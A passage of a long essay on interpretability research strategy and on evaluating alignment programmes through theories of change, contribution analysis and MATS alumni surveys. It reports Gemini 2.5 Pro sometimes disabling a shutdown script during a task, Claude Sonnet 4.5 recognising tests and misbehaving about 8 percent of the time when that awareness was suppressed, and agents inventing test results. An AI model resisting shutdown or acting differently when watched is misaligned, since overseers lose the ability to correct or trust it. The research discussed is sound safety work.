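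Rohin Shah, of Google DeepMind, replied that Segerie's two main worries about harm apply to nearly any method of building aligned models. If taken seriously, the worries that the work could improve capabilities and that models could learn to fool it would count against most alignment research. Shah thought interpretability could give other safety methods new abilities. In a debate between two AI systems, for example, each might criticise the other's internal reasoning as well as its stated argument. He also favoured trying interpretability on practical tasks, even where another method might do better, because a practical task "keeps you honest".

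Ryan Greenblatt largely agreed with Segerie about the mechanistic branch, but he also defined success: researchers should be able to pick a part of a model at random and explain it so well that, roughly speaking, the explanation captures 90 percent of the computing power that went into training it. He guessed that a well-known study of how an image model detects curves fell well below 10 percent. His standard gave the field a demanding target, which neither the list nor most of the critique had provided.

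A later reply, *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, pointed out that a critic making such a sweeping case has to show that interpretability fails to improve safety noticeably in the vast majority of plausible futures, while a defender needs only a few good routes to impact.

### Testing sparse autoencoders

Many of Nanda's routes would be much easier if researchers could split a model's activity into parts that people can understand. Single neurons are poor candidates because each tends to respond to several unrelated concepts. The likely cause is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) described solving this problem as the foundation for the rest of the field.

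The favourite solution was the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activity as a mixture of many thousands of "latents", only a few of them active at once. Researchers hoped each latent would match one concept. In an earlier progress update, Google DeepMind's team named scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models as one of its two main goals. The team mostly measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reproduce the original activity with few latents. Since nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a model, a better score didn't show that the latents were useful.

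The research programme therefore depended on an assumption that it couldn't check with its usual measurements. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), members of the team, found a way to check it. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders would eventually help with ambitious goals, they should already make some practical task easier.

They chose the task of recognising harmful intent in a user's prompt, including when the user adds a "jailbreak", text meant to get round a model's safety training. Using a nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 model, they trained classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They compared the results with those of a linear probe on the model's raw activity. The scores again run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for ranking every harmful prompt above every harmless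 one.

| Method | Familiar kinds of prompt | New datasets and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw activity | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One latent | Too weak to fit even the training examples | Below the linear probe, though sometimes close after extra training on chats |
| About 20 latents | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the autoencoder's copy of the activity | Less than 0.003 below the raw version | 0.039 to 0.048 below the raw version |

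The team had expected the classifier built from a few readable concepts to do better on the new prompts, because it should ignore accidental patterns in the training data that a probe with access to everything might pick up. The last row suggests that it failed partly because the autoencoder discards some of the relevant information.

The comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders because the team had already used them to clean the data, having learned from one latent that only the harmless examples contained questions. Without that discovery, the linear probe might have learned to detect question marks. Smith and colleagues also admitted that they were no longer sure even a perfect autoencoder should outperform the probe, because "harmful intent" may not reduce to a few simple concepts.

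The result on one task wouldn't have changed the team's plans by itself, but other researchers were getting similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) found that autoencoders sometimes outperformed ordinary methods on individual datasets but gave no consistent improvement when added to a set of those methods. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers recalled being repeatedly "tricked by promising results" that disappeared when they found a stronger method for comparison. Other groups had poor results when they used autoencoders to make models forget information or to steer their behaviour. However, Anthropic reported that autoencoders had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology.

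Smith and colleagues concluded that sparse autoencoders were unlikely to be a "game-changer" and that the field had probably invested too much in them. The team gave this research lower priority but kept using the autoencoders to explore data and puzzling behaviour. It was also impressed by how little compute linear probes needed and how reliable they were. That is mildly encouraging for the honesty team, which had considered a probe as its alternative route, though harmful intent in a prompt is probably easier to detect than a lie by the model.

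### How the stated routes changed

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a wider change of approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had given up on fully reverse-engineering models. Its researchers would now pick a problem that matters for the safety of very capable AI, find a measurable task on today's models that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. Researchers following their curiosity should stop after about two weeks and look for a task that shows they have learned something real.

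The team's first reason was that progress towards full understanding had been disappointing, and most existing methods worked poorly on models that act as agents or reason at length. Its second was that models had become much more interesting to study, because they now showed behaviour that safety researchers had previously only predicted.

Its main example came from Anthropic, where tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned behaviour, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared a single pair of prompts to find a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this awareness. When they subtracted that direction, the model misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than the single pair of prompts. Subtracting the direction may have caused some of the misbehaviour rather than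 revealing it, though DeepMind's team doubted this.

Google DeepMind's companion piece set out new routes to impact. Compared with the 2022 list, they ask much less of each link:

| Who would act | Nanda's list, 2022 | Google DeepMind, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | Check a finished model and release it only if it seems safe | Investigate one harmful action and gather evidence on whether the model was scheming or confused |
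| Developers | Put a tool into training that keeps the model aligned | Watch models at work with cheap probes; influence training where better data can't solve the problem |
| Alignment researchers | Predict future systems from an understanding of current ones | Show other safety researchers what their methods changed inside a model; stop models recognising tests |

The team described the change for auditors as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". Evidence about one incident is far easier to obtain than proof that a model is safe, but auditors usually get it after the model has done something wrong. The adoption link also became more concrete when Google DeepMind advertised jobs in a new group that would use such methods to make models safer in production.

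The statement includes a case that supports Segerie's 2023 prediction that people would learn more from prompting models and reading their written reasoning than from studying their internals. Researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would shut down before finishing them. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its chain of thought, suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it, and told it that shutting down took priority. It then always complied, so they never had to look inside the model. The Sonnet case counts against the prediction, because ordinary tests had failed and access to the model's internals exposed the problem.

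### Researchers who still want full understanding

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, replied the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). He compared the pragmatic approach to fixing software by changing settings until it works. Such a fix can break at any time, and future AI may be very different from today's. Someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

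Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models with most of their connections set to zero, then cut each model down to the parts it needed for a simple task. In 2022, researchers had needed more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total, to explain one simple behaviour. Gao and colleagues explained behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, making the models both larger and sparser made them more capable and their circuits simpler.

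These were small models the researchers had built to be readable, and Gao acknowledged that the method itself can't scale to frontier models. Parts chosen at random were generally much harder to understand than those in the selected circuits. On the strictest measures Gao could think of, every existing method scored zero. A January 2026 post that cited Gao's essay was about "uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters", which gives some idea of how much work remains.

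Ngo objected to the planning itself. Newton and Darwin could not have written a theory of change for their discoveries, and Ngo thought that looking for results within ten years steers people away from important science. DeepMind's team conceded that this might be true and wanted part of the field to do curiosity-driven work. But it thought researchers already favoured such work because they enjoy it, so the next person to join would probably do more good on a practical problem.

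Much of the debate since then has been about how to measure the field's success. Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue for judging it by the decisions and interventions it makes possible, which supports the revision. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 critique, warns that if interpretability always has to beat simpler methods on a practical score, only work that raises the score will survive, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. Both could be right, since the approach that produces more useful tools this year may leave people less prepared for a new kind of AI. Goodfire's agreement to help OpenAI monitor and debug a training run suggests that developers see some practical value in the field, but it hasn't yet shown that the work makes a model safer.

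### What the written routes contributed

The order of events suggests that experiments changed the team's mind, and that it revised its routes to impact afterwards. After Segerie's critique, the team still spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. Nanda, reviewing his own list, largely agreed with Ngo and Shah. The team lowered the priority of autoencoders only after its own tests and similar results elsewhere, and published its new routes to impact later in 2025. According to Google DeepMind, without practical tasks the team would have struggled to make that decision with any confidence.

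The written debate probably had some influence on which experiments people ran. Shah, who had recommended practical tasks in 2023, co-authored the autoencoder tests. The team later thanked Shah for being right about many of its new ideas "well before we were", and thanked outside critics, including Greenblatt.

But the list didn't make the disagreement testable. None of its entries named sparse autoencoders, so their poor results didn't rule out any route. The results also didn't show that Segerie was right to prefer methods that ignore a model's internals, because the linear probe that outperformed the autoencoders also uses those internals. Nanda prefers to keep many routes open rather than plan backwards from a single "fragile theory of change". That flexibility helped his team drop one tool and carry on, but it also means that hardly any result could persuade someone to leave the field.

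A better map would have put the assumption about autoencoders next to the routes that depended on it. In early 2024, for example, the team could have written that an autoencoder should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar jailbreaks by the end of the summer, and that half the people working on autoencoders would move to other work if it didn't. The team regretted that its first six months of work on autoencoders had taught it little about whether they worked, so a test like this might have saved much of a year.

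The public record is mostly what researchers chose to write about their own reasons. Nanda had moved away from hoping for full reverse-engineering by the time he spoke to Rob Wiblin in July 2025, but outsiders can't tell how much of that change came from arguments and how much from results, or whether the team would have run the same tests if nobody had written the list or the critique.

Judging whether the new routes are better is even harder, because nobody has traced one all the way to a prevented harm. The team's best example is the Sonnet 4.5 audit, and the team's account of it includes the 8 percent figure but no decision that Anthropic made differently as a result.

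## Checking the map against results

Google DeepMind's interpretability team could have decided in advance which result would make it give up on autoencoders. A team can do the same for every link in its map. It picks one indicator that would show whether the link holds, a date for checking it, a person who has to do the checking, and a response if the link has failed. The honesty team might write this, again with invented thresholds:

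| Link | Indicator | Review date | Owner | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The method works on small open models | On the private test, models admit at least 70% of their rule-breaking and confess falsely in under 5% of clean jobs | 31 March 2027 | The researcher who didn't design the method | End the project |
| 2. It works on frontier models | A commercial model, trained through a public fine-tuning service, does as well | 31 May 2027 | The same researcher | Try for two more months, then end the project |
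| 3. A developer adopts it | A developer has committed computing time to a trial | 30 June 2027 | The team's leader | Offer the tests to outside evaluators, and end the project if none accepts by December |
| 4. The honesty lasts | After ordinary reward training, an open model still admits at least 80% of what it admitted before | 31 October 2027 | A colleague from another group | Work on probes instead |
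| 5. The reports change a harmful decision | The release committee can name a decision it changed because of a confirmed admission | After the second release | An outside evaluator | Tell the funder, and stop promoting the method |

Two of these indicators are the team's earlier signposts. The team picks only one indicator per link because, with five, it could report whichever looked best. The owner of the first link didn't design the method, so they have less reason to keep rerunning the test until it passes.

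The last column is the most useful and the hardest to write honestly. After a year's work, a model that reports 62 percent of its rule-breaking will look promising to the people who trained it, even if they had set the threshold at 70 percent. They may be right to continue, but they will have to explain to each other, and preferably to their funder, why that threshold was wrong.

### Why teams count papers and hires

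Many teams would find the first row of that table easy to fill in and the last nearly impossible. In *Contribution Analysis* (2008), a guide from the agricultural research initiative ILAC, the evaluator John Mayne explains this difference by how much control a programme has. The honesty team controls its own paper and can see how the training staff react to it, but it never meets the release committee.

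The team knows when its paper came out, but only the developer knows how it trained its model, and the developer may treat this as a trade secret. Prevented harm is even harder to measure, because if an attack on the hospitals never happens, there is nothing to count. Papers also tend to appear before a grant ends, which is when the team has to report something.

MATS's recruitment post *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports 446 fellows, more than 150 papers, over 7,400 citations, and about 80 percent of alumni working in AI safety or security. These figures are impressive for a programme that trains researchers, but none of them shows whether the research changed what any developer did, and citations mostly reflect other researchers' interest.

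A team can correct some of this imbalance by reporting each output next to the outcome it was supposed to cause. "One paper published, no known user" is embarrassing to write, but a funder learns more from it than from a download count.

### Did the team's work matter?

Suppose no developer replied to the honesty team, but in February 2028 one announces that its coding agent now reports skipped steps because of a training method much like the team's. The team wants to know whether its paper contributed, but it can't rerun 2027 without the paper to see what the developer would have done. Mayne devised contribution analysis for situations like this, where an experiment is impossible. The evaluator builds an account of how a result came about, then looks for evidence that would support or undermine it.

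The first step is to state the claim. A company adopts a method for many reasons, so "Our paper caused the adoption" is too strong. BetterEvaluation's *Contribution analysis* recommends asking whether it is reasonable to conclude that the work contributed, and what role it played. Mayne's guide also advises checking at this point whether an important contribution is even plausible for a programme of that size. Two outside researchers are unlikely to be the reason a large company cares about honesty, but they could easily have influenced how the company tests for it, so the team decides to examine that claim.

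The next step is to map how the change happened. World Bank evaluators recommend doing this before working out the programme's part in the change, which makes it harder for a team to overstate its own role. Somebody at the developer must have noticed the false reports and proposed training the model to admit them. Staff must then have shown that this worked, chosen a version and used it on a model for release. The team's paper could have affected the proposal, the tests, the choice of version or none of them.

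The team then gathers evidence on each link. It reads the developer's technical report and talks to one former and one current employee. Nielsen and Lemire (2026), in *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis*, include a template for sorting this kind of evidence, which the team shortens:

| Possible contribution | Evidence | For or against | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper gave staff the idea | The former employee remembers experiments in April 2027, two months before the paper came out | Against | Medium |
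| The paper influenced how staff tested the method | The developer's report uses an unusual scoring rule that the team invented | For | Strong |
| The test results decided which version staff released | The current employee thinks so | For | Weak |

The developer's report also cites the team's paper, but a citation is much weaker evidence than the scoring rule. Mayne and Barbara Befani suggested in 2014 that evaluators could use Bayes' rule to judge such differences. The evaluator starts with the odds that a claim is true, then multiplies them by how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

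Suppose the team starts with a 20 percent chance that its paper influenced the tests, or odds of 0.25. The developer would probably cite the paper if it had used it (90 percent), but might well cite it out of politeness if it hadn't (50 percent). The citation therefore multiplies the odds by 1.8, which raises the chance to only 31 percent. The scoring rule has perhaps a 60 percent chance of appearing if staff used the paper and a 5 percent chance if they didn't, so on its own it multiplies the odds by 12 and raises the chance to 75 percent. These inputs are guesses, but to choose them the team has to ask how easily it could have seen the same evidence if its work had made no difference.

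The fourth step is to weigh other explanations. The team finds that a customer complained publicly in March 2027, a month before the experiments began, that the agent had invented test results. The developer's training examples also closely resemble those in *Spilling the Beans* (2025). These findings explain the timing and the method better than the team's paper does.

The team can now write its contribution story:

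> The developer worked on false reports because a customer complained, and its staff built their method from research published in 2025. Our paper gave them a way to test for false confessions, and the results persuaded them to release the more accurate of two versions.

Finally, the team looks for weak points in the story and tries to find better evidence for them. The story's last sentence depends on one friendly employee. Mayne argued in 2019 that people's opinions about a programme's contribution shouldn't be central to a claim about it, so finding three more employees who liked the paper wouldn't help much. The team needs to know when staff chose the version and when they first ran the test. If the choice came first, the team has to cut the sentence and return to its map with a smaller claim.

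Mayne would accept the revised story if the theory behind it was plausible, the team did what it planned, the expected results occurred, and the team either ruled out other influences or gave them their share of the credit.

A story can meet all four conditions without showing whether the result would have happened anyway, which is what a funder most wants to know. *Making causal claims* (Mayne, 2012) defined a contributory cause as a necessary part of a package of causes that together were enough to produce the result. A different package might have produced it too. If another employee was about to write a similar test, the team's paper contributed to the result, but without it the developer would have released the same version a few weeks later. The team therefore has to ask separately what the developer would have done without the paper. BetterEvaluation warns that the method isn't suited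 to measuring how much of a result a programme caused, though some evaluators have tried to adapt it for this.

The team must also decide how far along the pathway to take the analysis. Weiss and Mayne would both let an evaluator skip the later links if earlier research has already established them, but few links in alignment are that secure. Nobody has shown that a model's confessions reliably stop harmful releases, so evidence of adoption can't substitute for evidence of prevented harm.

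A thorough analysis takes a lot of work. BetterEvaluation describes one in which evaluators examined whether two research centres had improved forest management in six countries of the Congo Basin. They interviewed 65 people, reviewed 130 documents and did three case studies. They concluded that the centres had mattered most through their contributions to national management standards and to the criteria for certifying timber companies. Nielsen and Lemire quote two evaluators with long experience of the method, who said they couldn't promise a rigorous analysis of "more than a few causal issues". A small alignment team should probably examine one or two links and ask an outsider to argue for the rival explanations.

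### What the MATS surveys leave open

MATS surveys its alumni about what difference the programme made. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024) covers its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023, and had a response rate of 46 percent. Of the 72 people who replied, 78 percent were working on alignment (49 percent in jobs or internships and 29 percent independently), and 68 percent had published alignment research during or since the programme, most commonly as a post on the website LessWrong.

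People who have left the field are probably less likely to answer the survey. If none of the 54 percent who didn't respond worked on alignment, the true share would be 36 percent, and if all of them did, it would be 90 percent. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone can't narrow the range. More recently, *Apply to MATS 9.0* claims that 80 percent of alumni who graduated before 2025 work on AI safety or security. If MATS looked up nearly all of them, the 2024 respondents may have been fairly typical.

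Even with a perfect response rate, the survey wouldn't show what MATS had caused. Of the alumni who responded, 78 percent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. That figure combines two very different answers, since a person can say "possibly" with almost no confidence. Alumni also can't observe the career they would have had otherwise. One respondent would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, and was less than 70 percent sure that this was a change for the better.

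Some answers are specific enough to investigate. One was that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS, and Apollo's chief executive has said nearly the same in public. An evaluator could ask the founders how they met, what each was planning before the programme, and who else was trying to start an auditing organisation. One such case could matter more than the average effect on all the other alumni.

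MATS ran another survey in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. MATS says the sample leans heavily towards engaged and successful alumni, and treats the results as an upper bound on the programme's effect. It gives no response rate, but if it wrote to all of the roughly 450 people it had trained by then, about 27 percent replied.

The results are hard to interpret even as a description of the respondents. All six respondents from one 2024 group had published something, compared with 33 percent of the 18 from the newest group, but the newest group had much less time to publish. Reportedly, 94 percent of the newest group worked at an AI safety organisation and 100 percent at a frontier lab, so the categories must overlap.

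The 2025 survey also asked how MATS had helped. Better research or technical skills came first, with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger CV with 30, professional connections with 24 and a mentor's reference with 21. MATS concluded that connections and credentials mattered most, which is true only if the last three categories are combined. A programme that took this conclusion too literally might cut training, even though skills were the most common answer.

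### Comparing alumni with near misses

Comparing the last applicants admitted with those who just missed would give a better estimate of the programme's effect. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, has said that many rejected applicants are very capable researchers or engineers. Many would presumably have done well at MATS, and some will have joined the field anyway. If 80 percent of the last applicants admitted and 55 percent of those who just missed work in AI safety two years later, the programme's effect is closer to 25 percentage points than to 80.

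MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* contains enough detail to plan such a comparison. About 2,200 people applied for the summer of 2026. Scores from an AI grader helped decide which 600 or so reached the final stage, where research groups ranked applicants, and MATS made about 120 offers. The useful comparison is between the last people to receive offers and the first on the waiting list for the same research group. Comparing people on either side of the cut-off for the final stage wouldn't work. In the empirical track, no research group ranked any of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who had passed in the normal way, so people just above the cut-off were about as unlikely to get in as those just below it.

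That comparison has problems. Groups rank people for good reasons, and with about 100 mentors for 120 places, the first person on a waiting list may be clearly weaker than the last one admitted. With 60 people on each side, the estimate of 25 points could be off by about 16 in either direction. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about 26 percent of the 2026 applicants had applied before, so some narrowly rejected applicants will get in later and must stay in the comparison group. Rejected applicants also have little reason to answer a survey, so MATS would do better to look up their jobs and papers.

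Even a clean result would only show the effect on individual careers. If an alumnus takes a job that a rejected applicant would otherwise have got, this counts as a success for MATS in the comparison, though the field has gained only the difference between the two people's work.

### Does making these maps improve programmes?

Reviews of how evaluators use theories of change mostly cover health and social programmes. Coryn and colleagues (2011) compared 45 theory-driven evaluations from 1990 to 2009 with what the textbooks recommend. They concluded that evaluators had not used the programme's theory in any meaningful way to choose their questions or to plan, carry out and interpret their studies. Many had stated a theory and then done much the same study they would have done without one.

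Breuer, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Using theory of change to design and evaluate public health interventions*, found 62 papers published between 1999 and 2013. Of these, 49 described how people had developed a theory of change and 49 described using one in an evaluation, but only 18 described using one to design the programme. In 44 papers, the authors displayed or described the theory itself:

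| Part of the theory | Papers that included it, out of 44 |
|---|---|
| Long-term result | 40 |
| Steps towards it | 33 |
| Assumptions | 7 |
| Indicators | 4 |
| Timeline | 4 |

The papers therefore most often left out the parts of the theory that results could contradict. Only four of the 62 papers identified a place where the theory had failed, and three reported unexpected consequences. Two described using the theory to choose indicators for monitoring a programme as it ran. Some of the teams may have done more than they reported, since journal articles are short. Breuer and colleagues didn't assess the papers' quality, because there was no agreed standard for a good theory of change. They also found no study that combined a theory of change with a randomised trial.

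Newer reviews of related methods reached similar conclusions. Renmans and Pleguezuelo (2023), in *Methods in realist evaluation*, reviewed realist evaluations, which try to explain which mechanisms work in which settings, and found that theory often played no part in choosing methods or people to study. Nielsen and Lemire, who searched only evaluation journals, reviewed 33 articles by other evaluators on contribution analysis, along with 20 publications by Mayne. Most of the evaluators who tried the method called it useful, but they were judging their own work. Nielsen and Lemire want the field to develop quality standards. The World Bank's evaluators found that their colleagues had underused contribution analysis or applied it inconsistently, and published guidance in 2026 to correct this.

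These reviews show that people often use maps badly. They can't show whether using a map well leads to better results, because none of them compared programmes that had a map with similar programmes that didn't. Even if programmes with good maps did better, the reason might be that competent teams are more likely to draw good maps.

MATS could test this with its own fellows, since it has asked earlier participants to write theories of change. It could randomly choose half of the 120 people in a cohort to draw a map before they settle on a project, and give the others the same number of hours with their mentors. Two years later, judges who didn't know who had drawn a map could count how many projects someone outside the research group had used. With 60 people in each half, the trial would probably detect a rise in the share of projects used from 10 to 30 percent, but usually miss a rise from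 10 to 15 percent.
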